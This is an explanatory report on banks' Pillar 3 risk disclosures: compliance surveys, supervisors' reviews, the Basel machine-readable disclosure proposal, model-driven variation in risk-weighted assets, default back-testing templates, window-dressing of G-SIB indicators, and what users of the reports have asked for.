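In 2012 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, announced the formation of an industry group called the Enhanced Disclosure Task Force. Its members included investors, analysts and people from global banks, asset managers, credit rating agencies and audit firms. It made 32 recommendations for better risk disclosure, which went beyond Pillar 3 by also covering how banks measure risk for their own purposes and in their accounts. Banks then assessed how far they had followed the recommendations,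 and some of the task force's investors and analysts, known as the User Group, made a separate assessment.

The banks reported that they had implemented 34% of the recommendations in 2011 and 50% in 2012, and expected to reach 72% in 2013, according to *Enhanced Disclosure Task Force publishes progress report*, a notice from CLMR, a research centre at the University of New South Wales. *FSB welcomes second implementation progress report by the Enhanced Disclosure Task Force* (2014), from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, gives the rate they later reported for 2013 as 73%. For recommendations that called for figures, the rate rose from 40% to 70%.

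The FSB's *2015 progress report on implementation of the EDTF principles and recommendations* (2015) gives an implementation rate of 82% for 2014, up from 75% a year earlier, based on 40 large banks. The FSB described this as the percentage of firms that had fully implemented the recommendations. Calver and Owladi's chart of the same surveys, however, shows the percentage of recommendations implemented, which fits the earlier figures better.

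According to the FSB's account of the 2013 exercise, the User Group found less implementation than the banks claimed. Calver and Owladi point out that the group's 2015 results were again lower than the banks', especially for credit risk, and specifically for derivatives and off-balance-sheet exposures. According to the FSB (2015), Canadian and UK banks had made the most progress, while in countries where banks had started later, such as China and Japan, implementation was lower and the two assessments were further apart.

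The banks may have been honest, since a bank that has published part of what a recommendation calls for may consider it done, even if an analyst who needs the missing part does not. Banks make the same kind of judgement in Pillar 3 when they decide that a row is immaterial or that a short explanation is enough. The task force's experience suggests that banks are likely to overstate their own compliance, and that readers can usefully check their statements.

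No further survey followed. *Enhanced Disclosure Task Force completes its work* (FSB, 2016) announced that the FSB had disbanded the group because another round was unlikely to produce significant increases.

### What changed with fixed templates

In December 2016 the EBA issued guidelines that brought the Basel Committee's 2015 templates into line with EU law. It later examined how 12 systemically important banks had applied part of these guidelines in their end-2018 reports and, for some matters, their June 2019 reports. EBA (2020) found that common formats had made banks' reports more consistent and easier to compare, but that banks still omitted information without giving a reason, as CEBS had found ten years earlier.

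Risk.net, a financial trade publication, drew on this review for *The open data revolution in banking falls short*. It reported that banks had left some compulsory templates partly or entirely empty without explanation and had labelled templates and tables inconsistently. Some banks had published their Pillar 3 report as an appendix to an interim report or in a hard-to-find part of their website.

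The following table compares the reports from before and after the change:

| Aspect | Before templates (2008–2010 reports) | With templates (mainly 2018 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of figures | Each bank chose its own | More consistent, though labels and structure still differed |
| Ranges for default risk | From two to 19 grades | Seven prescribed ranges, plus one for defaulted loans |
| Reasons for omissions | Rarely given | Still missing in some reports |
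| Finding the report | Unclear location at some banks | Still unclear at some banks |
| Explanations in words | Often generic | Inconsistent between banks |
| Changes over time | Few reports with earlier figures in the first year | Banks calculated changes in different ways |

The clearest gain is in the ranges for default risk, and it comes directly from the design of template CR6, which covers credit risk under internal models. A bank may add finer ranges but may not change the prescribed ones, so a reader can add up the loans in each range and compare banks. This was impossible when one bank had two grades and another had 19.

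The remaining problems have different causes. A bank that leaves a compulsory template empty without a reason is already breaking a rule, so another rule may not help much. The interim reports were short partly because the law allowed it. Risk.net pointed out that European banks had to publish the full set of disclosures only once a year, and that many large eurozone banks gave comprehensive data only for June and December. Among the systemically important US banks, only JP Morgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo gave a detailed breakdown of risk-weighted assets for counterparty credit risk.

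None of this precisely measures the effect of templates. The EBA scored 20 banks in 2011, but in 2020 it described its findings on 12 banks mainly in words. The later sample also contained only systemically important banks, which probably have more staff for disclosure than smaller ones. No review covered similar banks that had continued without templates.

Reports have also become longer. Calver and Owladi counted the pages in the main Pillar 3 reports of six large UK institutions (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, RBS and Standard Chartered) and found steady growth from 2008 to 2016. Lengths differed widely between banks, partly because banks may refer readers to other documents, whose pages were not counted. Calver and Owladi attribute the growth to new disclosure requirements, but the templates can explain only the last part of it, since UK banks first used them in their reports for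 2016.

Calver and Owladi compared the confidential reports on capital that banks send to supervisors with the Pillar 3 requirements. They found that a substantial part of the information had no public equivalent, so even a long Pillar 3 report can leave out much of what a supervisor knows.

In June 2020 the EBA replaced its guidelines with draft legal standards. Its *Final draft implementing technical standards on public disclosures by institutions* (2020) linked the public templates more closely to those returns.

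### Who checks the banks

Rules on omissions have little effect if nobody looks for the gaps. In the EBA's *Peer Review on Pillar 3 Disclosures* (2026), the EBA therefore examined the supervisors instead of the banks. It covered the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national supervisors of France, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden, for the period from June 2023 to June 2025. It rated each of them on four points:

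| Point | France | Italy | Poland | Portugal | Sweden | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar 3 in supervisors' manuals | Fully | Fully | Partially | Fully | Not applied | Fully |
| Arrangements for reviewing disclosures | Fully | Fully | Partially | Fully | Not applied | Largely |
| Process for assessing disclosures | Fully | Fully | Partially | Fully | Not applied | Largely |
| Supervision of banks' compliance | Largely | Fully | Partially | Fully | Partially | Largely |

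"Partially" means that some material risks remain unaddressed. Italy's central bank had one of the most thorough systems. Its staff use a checklist that links each disclosure item to the relevant legal article and shows how often a bank must publish it. It also has fields for exemptions, materiality decisions and the correction of gaps.

The Swedish supervisor had no specific process for regularly assessing banks' compliance with Pillar 3. It did not regard non-compliance as a significant risk to financial stability and used its staff for other work. But Swedish law requires banks to include detailed information on their capital in their audited financial statements, so auditors may check a Swedish bank's main capital figures more closely than in countries where the supervisor scored better. The audit does not cover everything in the templates.

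Four of the six supervisors had fully or largely embedded the requirements in their work, though the EBA (2026) said this of the supervisors in general when it announced the results, and reported "high compliance". It plans to check in two years whether the supervisors have acted on its recommendations.

Responsibility can also be unclear within a country. Accounting standards require some of the same risk information as Pillar 3, so a bank may answer to two authorities for similar disclosures. Bischof, Daske and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale of Two Supervisors*, used this overlap to study how having several supervisors affects compliance in form and in substance. They argue that coordination problems between regulators are common, but researchers often overlook them.

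### The machine-readable proposal

Until recently, anyone who wanted to compare banks usually had to find each report, open a PDF and copy out the figures. This is slow, and missing rows are easy to overlook. In December 2025 the Basel Committee proposed that banks also publish their figures in files that software can process without losing the meaning of each number. The proposal would not change what information banks publish.

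The proposal leaves out the 15 forms that contain only text. Banks had told the Committee that structured text would be cumbersome to produce, and the Committee expected it to bring little benefit to readers, whose software can already search ordinary documents. At least 60 of the other 67 forms would become machine-readable, which is 73% of all 82 forms. They include CR9, the template for back-testing default estimates, so it would be easier to see which banks had left it empty.

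The Committee had not decided about the remaining seven. Some have no prescribed layout for their figures, and others must follow the layout of the bank's accounts. The seven include CC2 and LI1, which connect the capital figures to the balance sheet. If these stay out of the machine-readable data, a program could compare the capital of many banks but could not trace it back to their accounts without the PDFs.

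#### Identifiers and formats

Every cell would receive a common identifier. In the Committee's example from KM1, the key metrics template, *f1* is CET1 capital at the latest date and *f35* is the same item one quarter earlier. Each identifier also has a longer, readable name, such as "KM1.Capital.AvailableCapital.Current.CET1.T" for *f1*. The list of identifiers and their definitions is called a taxonomy.

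Some countries already have their own labels. Brazil's label for *f1* is "km1_t.km1_regulatory_capital.km1_1", and Brazilian banks could continue to use it. The Committee would publish a table that matches national labels with its own, so software could translate between them. National supervisors could also add items. For example, if a country's banks divided the lowest range for default risk in CR6 into two, the new rows would have their own identifiers, and the table would show that they are not part of the Basel standard.

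For the files themselves, the Committee distinguishes between a data format and an exchange standard. A format such as CSV, a plain text file with values separated by commas, determines only how the data are stored. An exchange standard adds rules on the structure and meaning of the data, so that software knows that 240,000 is a bank's CET1 capital and not, for instance, its RWA. Banks or central databases would have to use at least one of four options:

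| Option | Exchange standard | How it stores the data |
|---|---|---|
| XBRL-CSV | XBRL, a standard for business reports | Table in plain text |
| XBRL-JSON | XBRL | Nested list of names and values |
| SDMX-CSV | SDMX, a standard for official statistics | Table in plain text |
| JSON Schema | JSON Schema, the simplest of the standards | Nested list of names and values |

The Committee would prefer each supervisor to choose one option for its country. A researcher comparing banks from several countries might still need software for all four options.

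#### Publication by banks or in a central database

Each country could choose between two publication methods. Under the decentralised method, banks put the files on their own websites, and the supervisor publishes a list of the addresses. This costs the supervisor less, and banks can post updates almost immediately. Under the centralised method, banks send their data to one database, where the public can download it. This is easier for readers and for small banks, which do not have to set up a machine-readable website.

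Either way, anyone could access the data for free and without a login, and could copy, process and republish it if they named the source. Banks would also have to keep publishing a PDF with the figures and explanations. The PDF would have to be searchable, so a bank could not publish scanned pages or lock the file with a password.

The Committee planned to issue the final standard and taxonomy at the end of 2026 and apply the requirement to reporting dates from 1 January 2029. Banks would not have to convert older reports, but they would include earlier figures where a template already contains them, as KM1 does for the four previous quarters.

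### How to retrieve one figure

Suppose a researcher wants a bank's CET1 capital on 31 March 2029, and the bank publishes its data on its own website. A computer program could find the figure in these steps:

1. The program opens a list on the Basel Committee's website and finds the address of the national supervisor's list.
2. In the supervisor's list, it looks up the bank's name or identification code and finds the base address of its disclosures.
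3. It adds `/v1/disclosures` to the base address and receives a list of the available dates, formats and templates.
4. It adds `/v1/template/KM1/2029-03-31` to the base address and receives the bank's KM1 for that date.
5. It selects the entry for CET1 capital.

If the bank had the same capital as the imaginary bank in the Committee's sample file, the entry in SDMX-CSV format would contain these fields, among others:

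| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Template | KM1 | Key metrics |
| TIME_PERIOD | 2029-Q1 | First quarter of 2029 |
| RelativePeriod | T | Latest date in the template |
| Measure | AvailableCapital | Amount of capital |
| Framework | Current | Under the rules now in force for the bank |
| Tier | CET1 | Highest-quality capital |
| UnitForValue | $ | US dollars |
| OBS_VALUE | 240000 | The figure itself |

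The "Framework" field distinguishes this figure from row 1a of KM1, which gives CET1 capital with the loan-loss accounting rules fully phased in (235,000 in the sample file). The two entries otherwise differ only in their values.

The program also needs the unit, because 240,000 could be in dollars, thousands of dollars or millions of dollars. If it is in millions, the bank has CET1 capital of $240 billion. A new template called MD1 gives the unit, along with the bank's name, country, supervisor and currency, and the date of the last revision.

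To get the same figure for another bank that publishes this way, the program only has to change the base address. Some banks might also offer an optional function that returns every available value of a single item, so a researcher could download a long series of CET1 figures in one request. A bank that corrects its data may keep the old version available, or it may replace it and give only the date of the latest revision. If the old version is replaced, the researcher would have to look for the original figure in the archived PDF.

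### Which problems the proposal would solve

The proposal would help with some of the weaknesses in the EBA's 2020 review more than others:

| Weakness | Likely effect of the proposal |
|---|---|
| Reports that are hard to find | Public lists would lead to every bank's data |
| Inconsistent labels and structure | Figures would have common identifiers, but text would not |
| Omissions without a reason | The bank would mark a deleted row "na" in the file, but readers would still need the PDF for the reason |
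| Figures that do not agree between templates | Anyone could test the links with software |
| Short interim reports | None, because banks would publish each template as often as before |

The biggest change could be to the audits. The supervisors' reviews covered between 12 and 25 banks because people had to read the reports. With machine-readable files, a supervisor or researcher could count every bank's missing entries each quarter and see which banks used "na" far more often than similar banks.

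The Committee does not propose any new assurance requirements, and each bank would remain responsible for the accuracy of its figures. The operator of a central database could check that a file has the right names and structure. Supervisors could also run automatic tests, but would not have to. Each bank would provide an email address for readers to report errors.

### The EBA's data hub

In January 2026 the EBA opened its Pillar 3 Data Hub, which publishes EU banks' disclosures in one place. It plans to extend the hub to small banks, which would greatly increase the number of banks covered. In the five countries of its 2026 peer review, 948 banks were subject to Pillar 3 in mid-2025, and the EBA classified 694 of them as small and non-complex. Poland had 482 of these.

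The EBA had experience with a smaller project, the "transparency exercise" it has run since 2013, in which it publishes data on individual banks with tools for downloading and analysing them. According to Calver and Owladi, the 2016 exercise covered 131 banks from 24 countries. By then the EBA relied mainly on figures banks had already sent to their supervisors, which saved work for both sides. Calver and Owladi add that banks submit better data to supervisors when they know the public will see the data.

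The hub also has to be updated for new requirements. In 2026 the EBA completed draft rules for templates on environmental, social and governance risks, shareholdings, and exposures to shadow banks, which are lenders outside normal bank regulation. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft ITS amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3172* (2026), the EBA will prepare an XBRL taxonomy for these templates so that the hub can include them.

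The Basel proposal would let a central database keep its own system for automatic downloads if that system was in place before 2029. The database would have to let users retrieve a list of banks and reporting dates, and any template for a given bank and date. It would also have to offer the data in at least one of the Committee's four options. European data could therefore be included in a worldwide comparison without every bank republishing its files. The Basel Committee has asked for views on a global database but has not decided whether to host one.

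### Same label, different meaning

A common identifier guarantees that two figures come from the same row, but not that the banks calculated them under the same rules. The Committee acknowledges in its proposal that national rules can give total RWA a different economic meaning in different countries, even though its identifier would be *f7* everywhere.

For example, the Committee's table could show the row that larger Australian banks add for interest rate risk. But a program that downloads only *f7* would put the Australian total next to the foreign ones without any warning.

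Differences in how banks calculate an existing row are even harder to detect, because they do not add a row. A bank may explain them in its PDF or in a footnote to the data, but the Committee would not require the footnote. An analyst who copies figures by hand might notice an explanation on the same page, but a program that collects one number from each of several hundred banks would miss it.

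## Do the same figures mean the same thing? Tests on identical portfolios

Suppose two banks hold exactly the same loans, worth 100 in total, and each has CET1 capital of 4. The only difference between them is their internal models:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 100 |
| Average risk weight | 20% | 35% |
| RWA | 20 | 35 |
| CET1 capital | 4 | 4 |
| CET1 ratio | 20.0% | 11.4% |

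Both banks enter their ratio in row 5b of KM1, which shows the CET1 ratio before the output floor. The two ratios share a label and a position, so they are comparable in format but not in measurement, because the gap of 8.6 percentage points comes entirely from the models. A reader who didn't know that the loans were identical would probably think Bank A was much safer.

Banks hold different loans, so a gap between their figures can reflect differences in risk as well as in method. Supervisors can separate the two by asking many banks to apply their models to the same borrowers or trades.

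### How estimates become a risk weight

A bank's credit risk model produces two main estimates. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. Banks using the advanced version of the internal ratings-based approach estimate both, while banks using the foundation version estimate the PD and use an LGD set by regulators.

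A formula in the Basel rules then turns the estimates into a risk weight. For home loans it amounts to:

Risk weight = 12.5 × LGD × (stressed PD − PD)

The stressed PD is the default rate in a year so bad that, according to the formula, only one year in 1,000 would be worse. The formula derives it from the ordinary PD, so the bank doesn't estimate it separately. The formula then subtracts the ordinary PD because capital is meant for unexpected losses, and banks should cover expected losses with provisions.

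In its report on the 2025 credit risk benchmarking exercise, the EBA (2026) gives a median PD of 0.76% for home loans at banks on the advanced approach. The stressed PD is then about 9.1%. The middle half of the banks had average LGDs between 12.6% and 22.4%. With the median PD, a bank at the lower end of that range would have a risk weight of 13% and one at the upper end 23%:

12.5 × 12.6% × (9.1% − 0.76%) = 13%

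12.5 × 22.4% × (9.1% − 0.76%) = 23%

The risk weight is proportional to the LGD, so a bank that halves its LGD estimate also halves its RWA. The lower estimate may be correct, for instance if the bank lends only half the value of a house and can recover its money by selling the house.

### Same borrowers, different models

The best-known test of this kind for credit risk is in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013). The Committee used supervisory data on more than 100 major banks and a benchmarking exercise with 32 large international banks, which covered loans to governments, banks and companies.

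The 32 banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but they disagreed on how risky the borrowers were. The Committee assumed each bank had a capital ratio of 10% and calculated how that ratio would change if the bank used the median risk weights from the exercise instead of its own. The change was about two percentage points, up or down, for the most extreme banks, and no more than one point for 22 of the 32.

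A two-point difference is large when the minimum CET1 ratio is 4.5%. But it is much smaller than the gap between Bank A and Bank B, and most banks were less than two points from the benchmark. The exercise also covered lending to governments, banks and large companies, which is difficult to model because these borrowers seldom default. The banks in the exercise therefore had few past losses from which to estimate a PD or an LGD.

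Across the wider group of more than 100 banks, the Committee attributed most of the variation in average RWA to differences in the banks' assets, which risk weights are supposed to reflect. It also found material variation due to the practices of banks and supervisors. One supervisory rule with this effect is the EU's minimum average LGD for home loans, which was 10% until the end of 2024. The EBA compared banks' regulatory LGDs with those in their accounts, where there is no minimum, and many of the accounting figures were below 10%. A bank outside the EU with identical loans and no such rule could have reported lower RWA.

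*Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA*, an article in GlobalCapital, reported a less favourable split. The EBA had found that differences in balance sheets and regulation could not explain half of the variation between banks' RWA. Modelling accounts for at most that half, because some of it may come from differences in borrower quality between banks with the same kinds of assets.

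#### Trading portfolios

Identical portfolios are easier to create for market risk, because a supervisor can specify the bonds, shares and derivatives and ask every bank for the risk of holding them. The Basel Committee published preliminary findings on trading books in January 2013, according to its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013), and the EBA runs a benchmarking exercise every year. In the latest exercise, 43 EU banks from 13 countries applied their internal models.

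According to the EBA (2026), the banks differed less than before in how they valued the instruments. The spread in value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, remained historically low. The banks differed more on stressed value-at-risk, which uses data from a past period of market turmoil, and on the incremental risk charge, which covers defaults and rating downgrades. These measures depend more on rare events, as the estimates for low-default loans did in 2013. The spread also persisted in commodities, where few banks took part and their practices varied.

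The EBA also tested the standardised approach to market risk, in which regulators prescribe the calculation. Banks' results for its main component still differed by 8% on average. Some banks converted foreign currencies differently or assigned the same share to different industry sectors. The EBA flagged seven banks for further review. Regulators can therefore reduce differences in measurement by prescribing a method, but banks still have to interpret it.

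### Benchmarking on banks' own loans

The EBA's latest credit risk exercise covers 99 institutions and uses data from the end of 2024. Unlike the Basel Committee's 2013 test, most of its published results compare the banks' own loan books. The differences therefore include real differences in risk, and they are large. For banks on the advanced approach, the EBA gives the following estimates, where the low and high figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles:

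| Type of loan | PD: low | PD: median | PD: high | LGD: low | LGD: median | LGD: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 0.38% | 0.83% | 2.42% | 21.2% | 33.4% | 44.6% |
| Other companies, except small and medium-sized ones | 0.94% | 1.73% | 2.65% | 19.0% | 26.3% | 42.2% |
| Home loans | 0.37% | 0.76% | 1.40% | 10.1% | 17.0% | 28.8% |
| Credit cards and similar | 0.42% | 1.37% | 3.70% | 32.6% | 55.8% | 78.9% |

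To find out how much of the spread in PDs was justified, the EBA compared the PDs with the share of borrowers who had defaulted over ten years. It divided the banks into four groups, from lowest default rate to highest. If the models measured risk in the same way, each group should have had clearly higher PDs than the one before.

The PDs generally rose with the default rates, but the groups overlapped widely. For companies, the two groups with the lowest default rates had similar PDs. Credit cards had the clearest separation, but many banks in the highest group still had the same PDs as banks in the group below. The EBA concluded that underlying risk alone did not appear to justify the spread. Its possible explanations include the length of the data series banks use, the safety margins they add, and the way they adjust their models to past defaults. It has not yet measured the effect of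 each.

The EBA had less success explaining the LGDs. A bank with more collateral should lose less when a borrower defaults, so the EBA compared each bank's average LGD with its loan-to-value ratio, the size of the loans relative to the collateral. For loans to companies, this ratio explained only 15% of the variation in LGDs. Among banks with ratios below 2.5, average LGDs ranged from about 10% to 40%. Part of the remaining difference may be real, because courts in some countries are slower or less effective at helping lenders recover their money.

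#### Signs of convergence

Since 2016, the EBA has tried to bring the models closer together with common definitions and guidelines, which it calls its roadmap. In a stable sample of 40 banks, the range containing 95% of the banks' average PDs for companies shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The spread among the middle half of the banks hardly changed, so the range narrowed because the extreme banks moved closer to the rest. PDs also converged for home loans and for lending to other banks, while LGDs showed no clear trend. A year earlier, the EBA (2025) had reported that the variability of RWA for credit risk was stable.

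The timing fits the roadmap, but the EBA says only that the work of regulators and supervisors "may" be responsible. Many banks had not finished changing their models by September 2025, more than three years after most of the changes were due.

Supervisors also assessed the deviations at 87 institutions. On average, they considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios, they judged 10–13% of estimates to be unjustifiably low, while the share they judged unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. If the errors were random, the two shares should be similar. The imbalance suggests that banks err more often in the direction that raises their published capital ratio, although supervisors may also look harder for estimates that are too low.

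Even a single bank can publish two different probabilities of default (PDs) for similar loans, one in its accounts and one in its Pillar 3 report. At the median bank, the accounting PD for company loans was 81% of the PD used for capital. It was less than 38% at a tenth of the banks and more than 174% at another tenth. Accounting PDs react to current economic conditions, whereas capital PDs should reflect a long-run average and include safety margins. Comparing one bank's accounting PD with another's Pillar 3 PD would therefore be misleading.

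### CMS1 and CMS2: modelled and standardised figures

Outsiders can't ask banks to run their models on a common portfolio. Their closest substitute is to compare each model with the standardised approach, using figures from two Pillar 3 templates. CMS1, published quarterly, compares modelled and standardised RWA for each type of risk. CMS2, published every six months, breaks down the credit risk comparison by type of borrower.

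CMS1 has four columns. Column a contains the RWA from internal models and column b the RWA from portfolios for which the bank already uses standardised approaches. Column c is the sum of the two, before the output floor. Column d is what the total would be if the bank used standardised approaches for everything. Bank A and Bank B use models for all their loans, so column b is zero. If the standardised weights for their loans average 60%, row 1 looks like this:

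| CMS1, row 1: credit risk | a: Modelled | b: Standardised portfolios | c: Actual total | d: Fully standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Bank B | 35 | 0 | 35 | 60 |

The reader now has a reason to doubt that Bank A is much safer. By the regulators' weights, the two banks have the same RWA and the same CET1 ratio of 6.7%. CMS2 can narrow down the cause. Suppose half of the loans are to companies and half are home loans:

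| CMS2 | Bank A: modelled | Bank A: standardised | Bank B: modelled | Bank B: standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 40 | 27 | 40 |
| Home loans | 8 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 35 | 60 |

The models give the same result for home loans, and the whole difference of 15 is in the loans to companies. The reader can then check CR6, which gives the average PD and LGD for each range of default risk, to see whether Bank A expects fewer defaults or smaller losses. The Basel Committee also expects banks to explain specifically the main causes of the difference between modelled and standardised RWA.

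The templates can't show whether Bank A's 12 or Bank B's 27 is more accurate, or whether the banks have the same loans. The equal figures of 40 show only that the two banks' loans have the same average standardised weight.

Comparisons between countries are less exact. The columns of CMS2 are fixed, but each country sets the rows to match its own categories of borrowers. A loan can also belong to one category under the bank's model and another under the standardised approach. In that case the Committee encourages the bank to explain the difference and estimate its size.

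### The case for models

Replacing banks' own models with uniform risk weights would remove the differences caused by the models, but it can also hide real differences in risk. Under the Basel standardised approach, a company without a credit rating normally has a weight of 100%, whether it is a stable utility or a struggling airline.

Two more hypothetical banks, C and D, each lend 50 to unrated companies and would lose 40% of a loan on default. In a normal year, 0.5% of Bank C's borrowers default and 3% of Bank D's do, so Bank C can expect to lose 0.1 a year and Bank D 0.6. Both have RWA of 50, so with the same capital they publish the same ratio despite this sixfold difference. Bank D can also charge its borrowers more interest without needing more capital, which gives Bank C an incentive to make riskier loans. Accurate internal models would give the two banks different risk weights and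 reduce this incentive.

The tests partly support this argument. Banks agreed on the ranking of borrowers in the 2013 exercise, and PDs in the EBA's data generally rise with actual default rates, so the models contain information about risk that a uniform weight would discard. The evidence that the estimates are at the right level is much weaker. This favours publishing both figures, as in CMS1 and CMS2, because standardised RWA limit the effect of an optimistic model and modelled RWA can show differences between borrowers with the same standardised weight.

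### CR9: predicted and actual defaults

CR9 comes closest to testing whether a model is right. Once a year, a bank reports the average probability of default it estimated for each range of risk, the number of borrowers in that range and the number that defaulted. It also gives the average annual default rate over at least five years, because a single year can be unusual.

Suppose Bank A's report contains this row for loans to companies:

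| Item | Bank A |
|---|---|
| Average PD | 1.0% |
| Borrowers at the end of the previous year | 2,000 |
| Defaults predicted by the PD (not in the template) | 20 |
| Defaults in the year | 30 |
| Average annual default rate over five years | 1.4% |

If the PD were correct and the companies defaulted independently, 30 or more defaults would occur in only about 2% of years. But companies tend to default together in recessions, so one bad year is weak evidence against the model. The five-year average is more worrying. A PD includes a safety margin, so it should normally be higher than the past default rate, but here it is lower. Unless those five years were unusually bad, Bank A's model is probably too optimistic.

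The EBA made a similar comparison for EU banks as a group. The banks' PDs were on average higher than the ten-year default rates for every type of loan. But since 2022, default rates have risen for most loans to households and small businesses, and some PDs have risen less than the default rates. The EBA warned that some PDs may have become less conservative, although banks may just be slow to update their models.

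CR9 is much less useful for borrowers that rarely default. A bank that has lent to 100 other banks, each with a PD of 0.05%, should expect one default in 20 years. Even if the true PD were four times as high, there would be a 37% chance of five years without any default. The template would then show a predicted rate of 0.05% and an actual rate of zero, which would make the model look cautious.

CR9 also covers only PDs. A bank that predicts defaults perfectly but assumes half the true LGD would look accurate in CR9 while reporting half the RWA it should. CR6 gives the bank's average LGD but no actual losses to compare it with.

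A bank may also limit CR9 to the key models used across the group. It must explain how it chose them and what percentage of each portfolio's RWA they cover. A reader should check this percentage first, because a good result for models that cover 30% of a portfolio is little evidence about the other 70%.

### Window-dressing

Two banks' figures can also differ in meaning if one bank window-dresses, temporarily shrinking its business for the reporting date. Its published figure is accurate for that day but not typical of the year.

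Most of the recent evidence concerns global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). Supervisors score each large bank on indicators such as its size and derivatives. About 30 banks score high enough to need extra capital, and the amount depends on which band the score falls into. A bank just above a threshold can therefore lower its capital requirement for a whole year by cutting its derivatives for a few days in December.

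BusinessLive's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024) cites a 2021 BIS paper which found that up to 13 EU banks would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements without window-dressing. A year-end fall in a bank's figures does not prove window-dressing by itself, since customers may also trade less in the last week of December. *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a Basel Committee working paper, looked for causal evidence in data from a quantitative impact study, in which banks supply figures to help supervisors judge a rule's effect. Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee's research attributed about half of the year-end contractions to window-dressing, and that banks made sizeable adjustments to derivatives in particular.

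GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three associations that represent banks and other financial firms, disputed this in a joint response to the Committee, writing that they did not believe the evidence was robust. Their members would bear the cost of stricter rules, so they have an interest in this view. They are right that year-end falls have several causes, but the Committee already allowed for that by estimating that window-dressing accounts for only half of them.

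Window-dressing also makes it harder to judge whether the G-SIB rules work. Another Committee study, as reported by BusinessLive, found that these banks had become less important in every category of the score over a decade. It concluded that the banks appeared to have adjusted their balance sheets in response to the rules. If the study used year-end data, some of that decline could be temporary.

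#### From year-end values to averages

In March 2024, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* called window-dressing "unacceptable" and warned that it could disrupt financial markets. The Committee proposed that banks report and publish the indicators as averages over the year instead of year-end values. It considered averages of daily, month-end or quarter-end figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

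The choice makes a considerable difference. Imagine a bank that has derivatives of 1,000 throughout the year but cuts them to 700 for the last five of its 250 business days:

| Method | Reported figure | If the bank also made a one-day cut at every other measuring date |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 700 | 700 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 925 | 700 |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 975 | 700 |
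| Average of 250 days | 994 | Not applicable, since every day counts |

Averaging quarter-end or month-end figures makes window-dressing more expensive, because the bank has to repeat it four or 12 times a year to get the full benefit. With daily averages, it can report 700 only if its derivatives average 700. But banks must then calculate every indicator each day, including some that they may now compile only for their reports.

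On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments to curb window-dressing in the G-SIB framework and a consultation on how the scores are calculated. If the amendments keep the daily averages the Committee preferred in 2024, a bank will barely lower its score by reducing its activity for a few days in December. The amendments do not apply to the CET1 capital and RWA in KM1.

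## Who reads the reports? Surveys, web traffic and the bank runs of 2023

A reader who doubts a capital ratio like Bank A's has to check it against several other templates. Market discipline works only if at least some people do this and act on what they find. Users have described their needs to regulators several times, and two studies used web server records to see which pages visitors open. The bank failures of March 2023 also provide evidence, because depositors and investors then had strong reasons to care about what banks had published.

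### What the rating agencies wanted

Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely banks are to repay their debts, have given some of the most detailed accounts of how they use Pillar 3. Mongiardino (2009), in *Pillar 3 Disclosures: The Perspective of a User*, told a CEBS roundtable that Moody's wanted to use the figures in its own stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a bad year. The reports had too little detail for this and were too hard to compare. One Moody's analyst thought Pillar 3 "must be failing" if even a very simple test meant asking the bank for more information.

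Standard & Poor's (S&P) had similar difficulties. Grunspan (2009), in *Standard & Poor's view of Pillar 3 disclosures' benefits and limitations*, praised the information on private equity holdings, expected losses and banks' promises to lend to off-balance-sheet vehicles. But some banks didn't make clear whether their credit exposures were before or after collateral and guarantees. Grunspan also showed how much work a comparison between countries can take, using the Tier 1 capital ratio of Commonwealth Bank of Australia in June 2009:

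| Step | Tier 1 ratio |
|---|---|
| Reported under Australian rules | 8.1% |
| Different treatment of mortgages and margin loans | +1.2 points |
| Future dividends | +0.4 points |
| Interest rate risk in the banking book | +0.3 points |
| Equity investments | +0.3 points |
| Other differences | +0.7 points |
| Adjusted to UK rules | 11.0% |

Copying the 8.1% into a table with British banks would have understated the Australian bank's relative strength by almost three percentage points.

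In April 2012 the EBA asked users which disclosures mattered most to them, to help it plan that year's review. According to the EBA's *Questionnaire on the identification of users/investors needs* (2013), the questions covered only areas where the previous review had found weaknesses, such as capital and internal models, and areas where the rules were new. The EBA asked respondents not to propose disclosures that EU law did not already require. It also welcomed answers from people who made little use of Pillar 3.

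The EBA's *Responses to the questionnaire on the identification of users/investors needs* (2013) lists only four published responses, from Moody's, S&P, Deutsche Bank and an association of property developers and builders in Zaragoza, Spain. None came from a fund manager or a group representing depositors. People who answer such a questionnaire are more likely than others to be users already, so the responses can show what committed readers want but not how many readers there are.

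Moody's wrote that it used Pillar 3 "extensively", for example to analyse a bank's capital structure and the average risk weights for different types of borrower. In its *European Banking Authority ("EBA") Questionnaire on the Identification of Users'/Investors' Needs* (2012), it complained that banks used different terms and ratios for the same key metrics, and that some reports left out developments in liquidity and funding. It proposed a prescribed template with standard definitions, updated at least twice a year. Banks would add free text on important risks the template did not cover, such as loans to a government in financial trouble.

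*DB Response to EBA questionnaire on the identification of users/investors needs* (2012) gives Deutsche Bank's views as both a user and a publisher of Pillar 3 reports, with contributions from its research analysts and the staff who prepared its disclosures. The bank agreed that comparing banks was difficult, but called strict templates "generally impractical" because banks used different methods to assess the same risks. It was willing to standardise some core items, including the definition of capital and parts of credit risk.

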